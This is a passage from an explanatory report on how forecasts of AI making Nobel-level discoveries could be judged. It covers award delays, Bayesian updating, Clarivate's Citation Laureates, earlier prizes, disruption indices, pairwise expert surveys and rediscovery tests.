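|---|---|---|---|---|
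| AI as laureate | Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | Median of June 2039 | Wins the prize |
| Prize for an AI's discovery | Clark | May 2026 | Discovery in April 2027, no date for the prize | Works with humans |
| Nobel-level discovery | Rodriques | October 2025 | 2030 at the latest | Probably works alone |
| Nobel-level discovery | Kitano | 2016 | 2050, as a target | Fully or highly autonomous |
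| Nobel-winner ability | Anthropic | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not specified |
| Nobel-winner ability | King | October 2025 | 2035 or 2075 | Not specified |
| Nobel-winner ability | 91% of responding Anthropic staff | August 2026 | 2030 | Not specified |
| Nobel-winner ability | 39% of US adults | August 2026 | 2030 | Not specified |

Only the surveys of Anthropic's staff and the US public can be compared closely, because they asked nearly the same question about the same year. Rodriques and Kitano describe similar events, but one is making a prediction and the other is setting a goal, so the 20 years between their dates do not show how much they disagree. Clark, the 2025 submission and the staff survey all suggest that AI will reach this level soon. But all three come from Anthropic, where people talk and share information, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement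 among three independent sources.

Forecasts of different events can still conflict when one event implies another. If an AI system working alone makes a Nobel-level discovery in 2029, as Rodriques's forecast allows, then AI was good enough to make one by that year, and both of King's dates were too late. The reverse doesn't hold, because AI could become good enough in 2035 and make such a discovery much later, or never. Clark's forecast implies little about the others, since a team could win with a system that had done only a small part of the work. The Metaculus median of 2039 doesn't contradict Rodriques's forecast, because the discovery could come in 2029 and the question could still be open in 2100 if the statutes had not changed.

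## What delay and scarcity do to a forecast

### The earliest possible prize

Jack Clark's forecast, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported it, gave AI 12 months from 20 May 2026. A discovery made at the end of that period, in May 2027, would come too late for that year's nominations. Someone would have to nominate it by 31 January 2028, and the earliest vote would be in October 2028, 17 months after Clark's deadline.

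An earlier discovery, made between June 2026 and January 2027, could win in October 2027, but that is still five months too late.

The same calendar sets a minimum wait for any discovery. A result published on 31 January, and nominated the same day, could win about eight months later. If it were published one day later, the minimum wait would be 20 months. Prizes rarely come that quickly. According to *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, physics laureates had won within a year of their discovery only four times.

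Neither of two possible exceptions would bring a prize before the deadline. If the Academy found no worthy work in 2027, it could hold the prize money over, and the May 2027 discovery might then win the 2027 prize in October 2028. The discovery could also confirm an old prediction by someone already nominated. The Academy could reward that person in October 2027, but the prize would be for the prediction and would still come after the deadline.

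### The chance of a prize by a given year

For later years, the chance of a prize depends on two quantities:

P(prize by year T) = w·F(T − d)

Here d is the year of the discovery and w is the chance that it ever wins. F(T − d) is the share of eventual winners that receive their prize within T − d years. Separating w from F helps because records of past winners provide evidence about F but almost none about w.

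The table applies illustrative values of F to a discovery made in 2027. These values are consistent with what Becattini and colleagues found for prizes since 1985. The two values of w are guesses.

| Prize by the end of | F | Chance if w = 75% | Chance if w = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| 2037 | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| 2050 | 53% | 40% | 13% |

The values of F may be too high for work done in 2027, because waits have been growing. Even with these values, a discovery with a 75% chance of eventually winning has only a 3% chance of winning by 2030.

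If the date of the discovery is uncertain, the forecaster has to weight the chance of a prize for each possible date by the probability of that date, then add the results. Suppose someone is sure that AI will make exactly one Nobel-level discovery, with equal chances of 2027 and 2034. With w at 75%, the chance of a prize by 2037 is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.04, or about 7%. A forecaster can therefore be certain of the discovery and still give a prize a low chance.

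Early prize forecasts are therefore a poor way to find out who understands AI better. Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by AI in 2027, and a sceptic gives 10%. If both accept the 3% figure, the optimist should give a 2.4% chance of a prize for it by 2030 and the sceptic 0.3%. If no prize comes, their Brier scores are about 0.0006 and 0.00001, both almost perfect. Their forecasts for a prize by 2050 would be 32% and 4%. A prize would then give the optimist a score of 0.46 and the sceptic 0.92, while no prize would give them 0.10 and 0.002. These scores differ enough to tell the two forecasters apart, but they have to wait 24 years for the result.

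### What the absence of a prize shows

Suppose that it is the end of 2030, no prize has gone to an AI's discovery, and someone who was 80% sure that AI had made a Nobel-level discovery in 2027 wants to know how far to lower that belief. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. If p is the belief beforehand and q is the chance that a prize would have come by now if the discovery is real, the new belief is

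p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.03, this is 0.776/0.976, or 79.5%. Four years without a prize have lowered the belief by half a percentage point. If there is still no prize at the end of 2050 and q is 0.4, the belief falls to 0.48/0.68, or about 71%.

A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the absence of a prize multiplies those odds by 1 − q. If no prize has been awarded, the odds fall to 3.88 to 1 by 2030 and 2.4 to 1 by 2050. These inputs are illustrative too, so the next table varies them.

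| Belief beforehand | No prize, q = 3% | No prize, q = 40% | No prize, q = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.5% | 71% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 38% | 23% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 13% | 7% |

The absence of a prize by 2030 should barely change any plausible starting belief. Even a longer wait can provide only limited evidence, because q can never be higher than w. If w is 75%, someone who started at 80% should still be at 50% after everyone who could have received the prize has died without receiving it. If w is 25%, the same person's belief should never fall below 75%.

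The lack of a Nobel Prize is weak evidence that a discovery is unimportant, as the theory of relativity shows. Albert Einstein published it in 1905 and 1915. The physics committee was under great pressure to reward him in the early 1920s, but some members doubted the theory, so he won for explaining the photoelectric effect instead. According to the committee member who wrote in The Conversation, no physics prize explicitly honoured relativity until 2020.

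The calculation also assumes that people could recognise a prize for an AI's discovery, but the citation might not make the AI's role clear. If observers would recognise only half of these prizes, q for 2050 is 20% instead of 40%, and the belief falls only to 76%.

A prize is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the Academy honours a finding and the record shows that an AI system made it, the estimated probability that AI has made a Nobel-level discovery should rise to nearly 100%.

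The case of an AI laureate is different because the current rules don't allow an AI system to win, even if it has made a great discovery. While those rules stand, q in the formula is 0, and the belief stays at exactly 80% however many Octobers pass. Suppose there were a 2% chance that the rules would change in time, and a system's discovery then had the usual 40% chance of winning by 2050. Then q would be 0.8%, and the belief would fall to 79.9%. A long run of Octobers without an AI laureate is therefore hardly any evidence about AI, because the statutes are enough to explain it.

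### The forty-first chair

How high w can be depends on how many discoveries compete for each prize. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Merton said that scientists who deserve a Nobel but never get one occupy the "forty-first chair". The name comes from the French Academy, which has only 40 seats and never gave one to Descartes, Molière, Rousseau or Proust. His examples of such scientists include Dmitri Mendeleev, who drew up the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, whose team showed that genes are made of DNA.

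Merton distinguished two errors, honouring inferior work and leaving out work as good as the winners'. Committees rarely make the first, which is why the prize keeps its prestige, but they cannot avoid the second because the number of places is fixed. As in the Bayesian example, a prize is good evidence of quality, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it.

The three science prizes can each honour at most two works, or six a year in total, but in practice they honour fewer. Schindler counted 71 works in 53 physics prizes, an average of 1.34 per prize, because only 18 of those prizes went to two works. If chemistry and medicine were similar, the three prizes would honour about four works a year. Committees could therefore honour some more works, though the limit of three people per prize would often prevent them from pairing two works that each had two discoverers.

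Suppose the three fields now produce 5.3 worthy works a year and four of them eventually win, which makes w about 75%. If AI raised the number of worthy works tenfold, to 53, w would fall to about 11% even if committees filled all six places every year. The chance that a particular discovery from 2027 wins by 2050 would then be 0.11 × 0.53, or 6%. Someone who was 80% confident in that discovery would still be 79% confident if it hadn't won by then.

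The conclusion changes if the forecast is of many discoveries rather than one. In this example, AI makes 48 additional Nobel-level discoveries in 2027. If each has a 6% chance of a prize by 2050, independently of the others, the chance that none of them wins is 0.94⁴⁸, or about 5%. Someone who was 80% sure of the forecast should be only 17% sure if none has won by 2050. The chances are not really independent, because a committee that distrusted AI's results would pass over all 48. But a forecast of many discoveries is still much easier to test against the prize than a forecast of one.

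Some evidence suggests that growing competition lowers a candidate's chances. Dolton and Tol (2026), in *The Process and Dynamics of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics, 1969-2026*, studied the economics prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also awards. For each year they listed up to 374 living economists who might have won, adding newcomers and removing those who had won or died. This avoids some of the problems with studying only winners. They found that a candidate's chance of winning fell as the total number of economics papers grew. However, the number of papers has risen fairly steadily, so other gradual changes since 1969 could have produced the same pattern, and they do not claim to have found a cause.

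Dolton and Tol also found that the economics prize rotates among the branches of the field, and that a branch is more likely to win the longer it has waited. If the science committees do the same, a large number of discoveries would have a worse chance of winning if they were concentrated in one area. Forty new materials, for example, would compete for the few years in which it was materials science's turn. But when Dolton and Tol used only the awards already made at each date, the rotation no longer clearly helped to predict which branch would win next.

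Abundance could also change what "Nobel-level" means. Omar Yaghi told Grove that chemists used to work in "a world of scarcity", in which one new material with a magnificent property could open up a large field and win a Nobel. He expects AI to produce many more such results, and future prizes to go to people who make a major impact on society. Merton had similarly noticed that work left out in a rich period is sometimes far better than work that wins in a poor one. An AI system might therefore make a discovery in 2035 that would easily have won in 1995 but is routine by 2035 standards. Whether a forecast of a Nobel-level discovery came true would then depend on which year's standard the judge used, and none of the dated forecasts specifies one.

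### Whether AI will shorten the wait

AI could also change F, but people disagree about the direction. Waits might shorten because AI could speed up the checking of results. Michael Levitt expects robots to do all experiments in less than ten years. If he is right, a dozen laboratories could repeat a surprising result within weeks of its publication. Quick outside checks helped AlphaFold 2 win after only four years.

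Yaghi doubts that AI will speed up the prize significantly, although it has transformed his own research. Making a particular crystal that captures carbon dioxide from the air used to take a team three to ten years, and with ChatGPT's help it now takes a few weeks. In one case his group described its methods to the model in a page and a half and, after three rounds of experiments over two weeks, had a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before. The time saved comes before the discovery, when the award lag has not yet begun. Yaghi thinks the slow part is developing an invention until its usefulness to society is proven.

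In Schindler's data for physics, the median gap between a surprising observation and its correct explanation was one year. An AI system that explained every such observation on the day it was made would save about a year in a typical case. Most of the wait for a prize came after the explanation, while other physicists decided whether to accept it and the Academy chose among candidates.

There is more room to shorten the delay for discoveries that theory had predicted, because most of the wait came before the observation, and AI might help people design better detectors. It would help less with digging a tunnel for a particle collider. A new drug also has to go through trials in which doctors follow patients for years, however quickly an AI system found the molecule.

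More AI-generated results could even slow down checking. Walter Gilbert, a 1980 chemistry laureate, warned Grove that people accept AI models' output as truth when some of it is wrong or made up. If false results increase faster than scientists' ability to test them, committees will have good reason to wait longer.

The wait for a prize also depends on how many discoveries are already in the queue. In the earlier example, 1.25 worthy discoveries are made each year and the committee always rewards the oldest one waiting, which leaves 31 in the queue after 125 years. If the rate of discovery then rose tenfold, a discovery made at that moment would wait 31 years. One made ten years later would wait 146 years, longer than its discoverer could live.

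Clancy's *Science is getting harder* notes that real committees still choose recent work about half the time if they consider it important enough. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Santo Fortunato says that "big-splash" discoveries have become rarer but still tend to win quickly. A committee with ten times as many candidates would probably choose the most spectacular recent ones and leave most of the others unrewarded. The average lag among winners might then fall even though the typical Nobel-level discovery became less likely to win. Many of the researchers passed over would also run out of time to win. Dolton and Tol found that an economist's chance of winning peaks at age 71 or 72.

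A few discoveries that are easy to check and immediately useful will therefore most likely win prizes very quickly, and w will be lower for everything else. Yaghi's view may well be correct for new materials but not for the next AlphaFold.

The disagreement makes almost no difference to forecasts that end in 2030. Even if AI doubled the share of eventual winners honoured within three years, from 4% to 8%, the absence of a prize would lower an 80% belief only to 79%. The disagreement matters much more for forecasts that end in 2050. With w still at 75%, the absence of a prize would lower the same belief to 62% if four-fifths of eventual winners received their prize within 23 years, but only to 76% if a quarter did.

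## Citations and other prizes as early signs

Forecasters who don't want to wait until 2050 could use a measure that is available sooner as a proxy for the Nobel Prize. Citations are the obvious candidate. A paper gains a citation each time a later paper lists it as a reference, and an important paper can collect hundreds within a year or two.

People have compared citations with Nobel Prizes since the 1960s. *Eugene Garfield, Francis Narin, and PageRank* (2013) describes how Sher and Garfield looked up the winners of the 1962 and 1963 science prizes in an index of citations for 1961. The average winner had 30 times as many citations as the average cited author. But only 42 of the 250 authors on a later list of the most cited had a Nobel Prize.

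Citations have since become a worse guide to who will win. In *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, Gingras and Wallace ranked the 500 most-cited physicists and chemists of each year and checked where the laureates stood shortly before they won. In the first half of the twentieth century, many were in the top 20 or 50. Since the 1970s, most have been outside the top 500, which makes prediction "almost futile". Both fields have split into many specialties, and the leading researcher in a small one may rank low among all physicists. Physicists also cite theory and particle physics much more than experiments and astrophysics, while the Academy spreads its prizes more evenly.

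### Clarivate's Citation Laureates

Clarivate, the data company that now owns Garfield's institute, runs the best-known attempt to identify future laureates. Since 2002 it has named Citation Laureates, researchers "of Nobel class" in medicine, physics, chemistry and economics. It starts with papers cited more than 2,000 times. According to Research Information's *Clarivate names 22 Citation Laureates for 2026*, fewer than 0.02% of the 67 million papers indexed since 1970 have been cited that often.

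That still leaves up to 13,400 papers. If the science prizes honour about four works a year, they have honoured only about 200 in the last 50 years, so 2,000 citations alone are a poor guide to a paper's chances. Clarivate's analysts rule out most of these papers. The company's *Recognizing Nobel-Class Research* says they consider novelty, effects on society, influence on related disciplines, other prestigious awards, and how well the work fits the history of the Nobel Prize.

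Clarivate (2025) reported that 89 of its 465 picks (19%) had won a Nobel by October 2025. It added 22 picks in September 2026, which brought the total to 487 and lowered the share to 18%.

The share of winners whom Clarivate had picked is much higher. Clarivate (2023) counted 71 successful picks just before that year's prizes. Clarivate (2024) counted 83, including eight new ones that year, so the 2023 prizes must have added four. Six more followed in 2025, so Clarivate had picked 18 of the 31 people who won in its four fields from 2023 to 2025, or 58%. *Pronostics Nobel* (2026), from the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, counts 30 successful picks from 2021 to 2025, or 59% of the 51 laureates.

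An invented field shows how both shares can be right. It has 1,000 prominent scientists, of whom 50 will eventually win.

| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will win | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Will not win | 135 | 815 | 950 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

The list includes 30 of the 50 winners (60%), but only 30 of the 165 scientists on it win (18%). A scientist's chance of winning is therefore 18% if they are on the list and about 2% if they are not, compared with 5% before checking the list.

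So far, 18% of Clarivate's picks have won a Nobel. That share will probably rise, because more than a third of the picks date from the last eight years and many of those people may still win. A pick who never wins isn't necessarily a mistake, since that person may belong in what Merton called the "forty-first chair", among those who deserve a prize but never receive it. Someone judging whether a discovery is Nobel-level could even treat the pick as a second opinion, whether or not the person later wins.

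Clarivate's picks usually come late. Among the 30 winners that Actu Alt Plus counted, the median wait between pick and prize was eight years, with a range from 0 to 16. If a discovery typically waits 28 years for a Nobel, the pick comes roughly 20 years after the discovery. Shimon Sakaguchi's timeline closely matches this, with a discovery in 1995, a pick in 2015 and a prize in 2025. Clarivate was much quicker with AlphaFold 2, naming its makers in September 2024, three years after their paper, but the Academy announced their prize the following month.

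The list does better when judged by discoveries instead of people, which is also the relevant measure for forecasts about AI. It had named only three of the nine 2025 science laureates, missing Richard Robson in chemistry, Sakaguchi's two co-winners in medicine and all three physics laureates. But it had recognised the subjects of the chemistry and medicine prizes.

Nobel precedent is a risky guide to new kinds of work. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton were the only 2024 laureates Clarivate had not picked. Hinton was one of the most-cited scientists alive, so a lack of citations can't explain why Clarivate missed him. Its analysts presumably did not expect a physics prize for neural networks, and they might be just as slow to expect a prize for something an AI system discovered.

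Committees can also pass over a whole field that forecasters expect to win. All three of Clarivate's physics topics for 2026 were in condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. On the morning of the announcement, 新智元's *今晚诺奖终极预测！凝聚态大热门，薛其坤领跑* (2026) predicted that condensed matter would win, partly because particle physics depends on huge teams, which makes it hard to choose three people. The Academy chose one person from such a team, IceCube's Francis Halzen. Laboratory News' *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named* (2026) lists six science laureates, none of whom won for a topic on Clarivate's 2026 list.

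### Prizes that often come first

Another prize can serve as a proxy because experts have already judged the work. Three of the best known are the Lasker Award, the Breakthrough Prize and the Wolf Prize, an Israeli award in several sciences.

新智元 reports that 26 of the 72 people who won the Wolf Prize in physics from 1978 to 2025 (36%) later won the Nobel. That is twice the share for Clarivate's list, though the Wolf winners have had more time on average to win a Nobel. Only 22% of the roughly 118 people who won the Nobel Prize in Physics between 1979 and 2025 had won a Wolf first. Because the Wolf typically honours only one or two physicists a year, winning it is stronger evidence of a future Nobel than being on Clarivate's list, but not having won it is weaker evidence against one than being absent from the list.

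| Work | Discovery | An earlier prize | Nobel Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs mechanism | 1964 | Wolf, 2004 | 2013 |
| Optogenetics | 2005 | Breakthrough, 2015 | 2026 |
| Chemistry behind mRNA vaccines | 2005 | Lasker, 2021 | 2023 |
| CRISPR as an editing tool | 2012 | Breakthrough, 2014 | 2020 |
| Gravitational waves | 2015 | Breakthrough, 2016 | 2017 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | Breakthrough, 2022 | 2024 |

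The table gives the year the organisers announced each award. All of these discoveries led to a Nobel, so they show how early another prize can come but not how often a Nobel follows. The Breakthrough Prize is the fastest. It went to the last three discoveries in the table within two years, which is soon enough to help settle a forecast about 2027. The Lasker came 16 years after the work behind the mRNA vaccines, and only once the vaccines were in use.

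The Breakthrough Prize is faster partly because it can be awarded on weaker evidence. In 2019 it went to three physicists for supergravity, a theory from 1976 that no experiment had confirmed. The Nobel committees have almost always waited for such confirmation. The Wolf Prize was also awarded for the Higgs mechanism eight years before CERN found the Higgs boson. A forecaster who counts these prizes as proof of a Nobel-level discovery is therefore using a lower standard of evidence than the Nobel committees, at least in theoretical physics.

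Other prizes often recognize the same discovery as the Nobel but a different set of people. For optogenetics, the 2015 Breakthrough Prize went to Edward Boyden and Karl Deisseroth. The 2021 Lasker went to Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Dieter Oesterhelt, who died the following year. The 2026 Nobel went to Deisseroth, Hegemann and Georg Nagel. Only Deisseroth received all three prizes. Henri Kagan shared the 2001 Wolf Prize in chemistry with Ryoji Noyori and Barry Sharpless. Noyori and Sharpless won the Nobel that same year with William Knowles, which reached the limit of three laureates, and Kagan had to wait another 25 years.

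Such disagreements matter less for forecasts about AI, because a prize to any of the people involved would be evidence of how good the discovery is, though poor evidence of how much of the work the AI system did. The Breakthrough Prize and the Lasker for AlphaFold went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, as the Nobel did. The organisers of these prizes have not yet had to say publicly whether an AI system could win one. More than 1,000 people shared the Breakthrough Prize for gravitational waves, so adding an AI system to that prize would not require leaving out a human contributor.

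### Measuring disruption

A discovery can have thousands of citations without changing the direction of its field. In 2017 Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a disruption index for patents, meant to distinguish inventions that replace earlier ones from those that build on them, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers. If a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors should cite it without also citing the papers it was based on. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, give the formula as

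D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. The index runs from −1 to 1, and high values mean disruption.

If 90 later papers cite only the new paper and 10 cite both it and the older work, D is 80/100, or 0.8. If another 100 papers cite only the older work, D falls to 80/200, or 0.4, which makes sense because much of the field has carried on as before. But the formula works poorly when the score is negative. If 10 papers cite only the new one and 90 cite both, D is −0.8, and adding the same 100 papers raises it to −0.4, even though none of them cite the new paper.

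The disruption index closely matches expert judgments of disruption. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), scholars nominated papers that had broken with earlier work and papers that had extended it. In a pair with one paper of each kind, the index would score the disruptive one higher 83% of the time. However, the four tests that Leibel and Bornmann review gave conflicting results on whether Nobel-winning papers score highly.

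| Prize-winning papers | Published | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 877 | 1902–2009 | 3.4 million papers from the same journals and years | Average in the top 2% |
| 557 | 1900–2016 | 557 papers from the same journal issues | No difference |
| 164 | 1964–2000 | 9,034 papers from the same journals and years | 0.071 higher |
| 268, some of them by Lasker winners | 1991–2014 | Papers with similar numbers of citations and authors | No significant link |

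Leibel and Bornmann trust the last two tests more, because databases often lack the references of very old papers and a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1. Those two tests still disagree, plausibly because the last one compared papers with similar numbers of citations. If prize-winning papers score highly mainly because they are cited so much, that comparison would remove their advantage.

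Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found good evidence for this explanation. They shuffled the links between papers at random while keeping each paper's number of citations and references the same. The 302 Nobel papers in their data still scored highly on the index, even though the shuffled links no longer showed which papers had built on which. Once they took citations into account, the index did not help predict which papers had won.

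They also found that the index can fail completely when two groups make the same discovery. Suppose that 100 later papers cite both groups and nobody cites the older work any more. Each group's paper scores 1. If the second group's paper had cited the first, all 100 later papers would count as citing both the second paper and one of its references, and its score would be −1. This could easily happen with ART, the enzyme system that both Anthropic and a Copenhagen team say they found. If the Copenhagen team publishes its work and cites Anthropic's report, the index could make its paper look like a minor follow-up.

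Kim and colleagues propose a measure that uses the whole citation network, so any single citation matters less. It compares the kind of work a paper draws on with the kind that follows it, and it helped identify Nobel papers. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, object that the original disruption index mostly rewards usefulness. People who use a piece of software or a laboratory method often cite it but not the earlier work behind it, because that history does not matter to them. Such citations make up about three-quarters of those that raise a paper's score, so a program like AlphaFold 2 could look highly disruptive just because many people use it. Fang and Evans' alternative raises a work's score when later papers cite it alongside work that grew out of it, and it identifies Nobel papers better than the disruption index.

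All of these measures are slow because they depend on later papers, and the original index can drift for a long time. Leibel and Bornmann describe two well-known papers from 1991 whose scores had not settled after 15 years. They also cite evidence that Nobel papers published since 1980 take longer to reach positive scores than older ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) reports that the index ranked Nobel-winning physics papers only slightly above the median paper five and ten years after publication, the ages that matter most for a forecast. On that evidence, the disruption index should not be used to settle a forecast about 2027.

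### Fame and AI-written papers

Well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Gingras and Wallace found a mild version of it after a Nobel Prize. Laureates' citation rankings did not rise further, but they fell more slowly than expected. A fair test of whether citations predict prizes should therefore count only citations made before the prize is announced.

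Discoveries by AI systems are famous from the start, because the companies that build the systems publicise them. Anthropic's report on ART could collect 2,000 citations over the years as an example of what AI can do, or as a warning about disputed credit, even if the enzyme turns out to do nothing of interest. A judge could correct for this by counting only the papers whose authors used the discovery in their own research. Fang and Evans used collections of citations labelled by purpose, which distinguish using a result from mentioning it or comparing something with it.

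AI systems that write papers can change citation counts without any change in the science. If the literature grew tenfold and reference lists stayed the same length, the total number of citations would also grow tenfold, and far more papers would pass Clarivate's threshold. Ranking papers against others from the same field and year would correct for this growth.

The disruption index could fall instead. A paper scores 0.4 if 90 later papers cite it but not its references, 10 cite both, and 100 cite only the references. If AI systems then write 800 routine papers that cite the references but not the paper itself, its score drops to 80/1,000, or 0.08, even though nobody has learned anything new about the discovery.

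Corrections for volume would not help if AI systems also choose references badly. A model that picks whatever is already well cited would strengthen the Matthew effect, and the citations in a thousand papers written with the same model might reflect a single opinion. Researchers can normally exclude self-citations by comparing authors' names, but that would not link papers written with the same model under different people's names. A company could also have its agents cite its own discoveries at almost no cost. It is hard to measure how much of this already happens because papers rarely record whether a person or a model chose each reference.

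Important work can also go almost unnoticed for years, as Peyton Rous's discovery of a tumour virus did. Such work would attract few citations or prizes at first, so their early absence is only weak evidence that a discovery is not Nobel-level. Suppose, as a guess, that by 2032 at least one of these signs would appear for 20% of Nobel-level discoveries made in 2027 and for 2% of lesser ones. Someone who was 80% sure that a particular discovery was Nobel-level should then be about 98% sure if a sign appears, and still 77% sure if none does. Two signs together would be weaker evidence than two independent ones, because Clarivate's analysts take other awards into account and everyone involved follows the same news.

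## Expert judgement and rediscovery tests

Specialists can judge a discovery before it has gathered citations or won prizes. They can read the paper, examine the evidence and compare the result with prize-winning work. Their opinions could settle a forecast, as long as somebody decides beforehand what they should judge and how to combine their answers.

### Criteria from a committee chair and a laureate

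The three criteria that Bengt Nordén gave Scientific American (usefulness, impact and a door to further understanding) are hard to use as a test of whether a discovery is Nobel-level. The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang, transformed astronomy and won a physics prize in 1978, but it has no practical use. It would fail if a judge required all three criteria in their everyday sense, yet thousands of papers a year would pass if any one were enough. Nordén's list also doesn't specify how much impact is enough.

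Stefan Hell considers recognising a finding's importance part of the discovery. He told Grove that people have come very close to Nobel-winning discoveries without realising what they had. He thinks that when an AI system produces an answer, someone still has to understand that it is right, confirm it in the laboratory and make sure the world knows why it matters.

The microwave background is at least a partial counterexample. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found it in 1964 as persistent noise in their radio antenna, and Princeton physicists led by Robert Dicke told them what it probably was. Penzias and Wilson won the prize, but Dicke never did. So the Academy has rewarded people who did not at first understand what they had found, although someone had to understand it before the prize could follow. Hell's criterion is therefore more useful for deciding who deserves the credit than how important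 a discovery is.

### Comparing discoveries in pairs

Judging which of two discoveries matters more is easier than judging whether one has enough impact. Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen relied on such comparisons in a survey they published in The Atlantic in November 2018. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading university departments judged 1,370 pairs of prize-winning discoveries, or about 15 pairs each. A physicist might compare the discovery of the neutron with that of the microwave background and choose the more important contribution to scientific understanding. Chemists and life scientists did the same for their own fields.

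Collison and Nielsen then gave each decade a score, which Clancy explains is the probability that respondents would prefer a random discovery from that decade to one from another. Physics scored poorly at first, partly because an early prize went to a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. Its scores were highest from the 1910s to the 1930s, the years of quantum mechanics, and Clancy says they have broadly declined since. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, with no obvious trend within that half. Clancy thinks even this is consistent with science getting harder, because the number of scientists and papers grew so much over the same period.

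A commentator in UnHerd (2018) thought the method so ingenious that it almost deserved a Nobel itself, while the blog Nanopolitan (2018) dismissed the article as click-bait. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), the graph stops at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won by 2018. Collison and Nielsen thought this shortage suggested decline, but censoring would also produce it. At least three more discoveries from after 1990 have won since: the planet that Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found in 1995 (honoured in 2019), the extremely short light pulses that Pierre Agostini and Ferenc Krausz produced in 2001 (honoured in 2023), and the high-energy neutrinos that IceCube detected in 2013, for which Francis Halzen won the 2026 prize.

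One Slashdot reader objected that comparisons of Nobel Prizes reflect the Nobel committee more than they reflect science. This is a serious problem for measuring the progress of physics, but it matters much less for judging a forecast about a "Nobel-level" discovery, because the committees' past choices give that phrase its meaning.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. Collison and Nielsen asked about scientific understanding, which is only one of Nordén's three criteria. The lighthouse invention would surely have done better if they had asked about usefulness. A new drug that an AI system found by trial and error might save millions of lives and still lose nearly every comparison. A survey meant to settle a forecast should also ask about benefit to people.

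The survey was also too small to rank individual discoveries reliably. If it covered 100 physics discoveries, each appeared in about 27 pairs, and a discovery that won half of its comparisons would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. Averaging over a decade reduces that error, but a forecast about one AI discovery needs many comparisons involving that discovery.

### Placing an AI's discovery among past winners

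Suppose that an AI system has made a discovery, X, and that earlier surveys have given five past winners in its field a strength. The middle one has a strength of 1. A common way to model such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

P(a judge prefers X to Y) = x / (x + y)

where x and y are the two strengths. Twenty judges now compare X with each of the five winners. The invented results are in the third column, and the last two columns give the number of judges the model would predict for two possible strengths of X.

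| Past winner | Strength | Judges who prefer X | Predicted if x = 0.5 | Predicted if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| D | 0.5 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| E | 0.25 | 13 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Total | | 36 | 36.2 | 50.0 |

The best estimate for X is about 0.5, level with D. With 100 independent answers, the plausible range is about 0.3 to 0.8, so X is probably better than the weakest winner and worse than the middle one. Whether X counts as Nobel-level depends on the threshold. Requiring it to beat only the weakest winner would be too easy if the set included the lighthouse work, but requiring it to beat the middle winner would set a standard that half of the winning work fails.

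Judges know what the old discoveries led to, but X is too new for them to know what it will lead to. The organisers could give them a short description of each past winning discovery as it stood when it was as old as X is now, but physicists would still know that the neutron led to nuclear power.

Language models have the same problem when used as judges. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a small open model had to pick which of two rival accounts was the real reinterpretation of the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48%, about chance, when the researchers renamed everything, so its apparent good judgement was mostly memory. One pair set relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of a medium that carries light. The model still picked relativity every time after the renaming, probably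 because the algebra revealed the answer. A stronger model might do better, but judging famous cases correctly would not show that it could judge a new one.

### Training a system on the past

A rediscovery test gives a system the knowledge of a past date and a problem that people solved later, to see what it could discover, whereas a panel can judge only a discovery that already exists. Demis Hassabis proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training a system on what was known up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

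General relativity is a demanding choice because there was so little data to learn from. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction invents a new explanation. Zahavy accepts that a large language model could plausibly do Einstein's deductions if given the premises. But there were too few observations to reach those premises by induction, and Zahavy argues that language models lack a mechanism for abduction.

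The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, and had used this to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would have these steps in its training data, but would still have to find curved spacetime and the equations of general relativity. A 1906 cutoff would test much more of what Einstein did.

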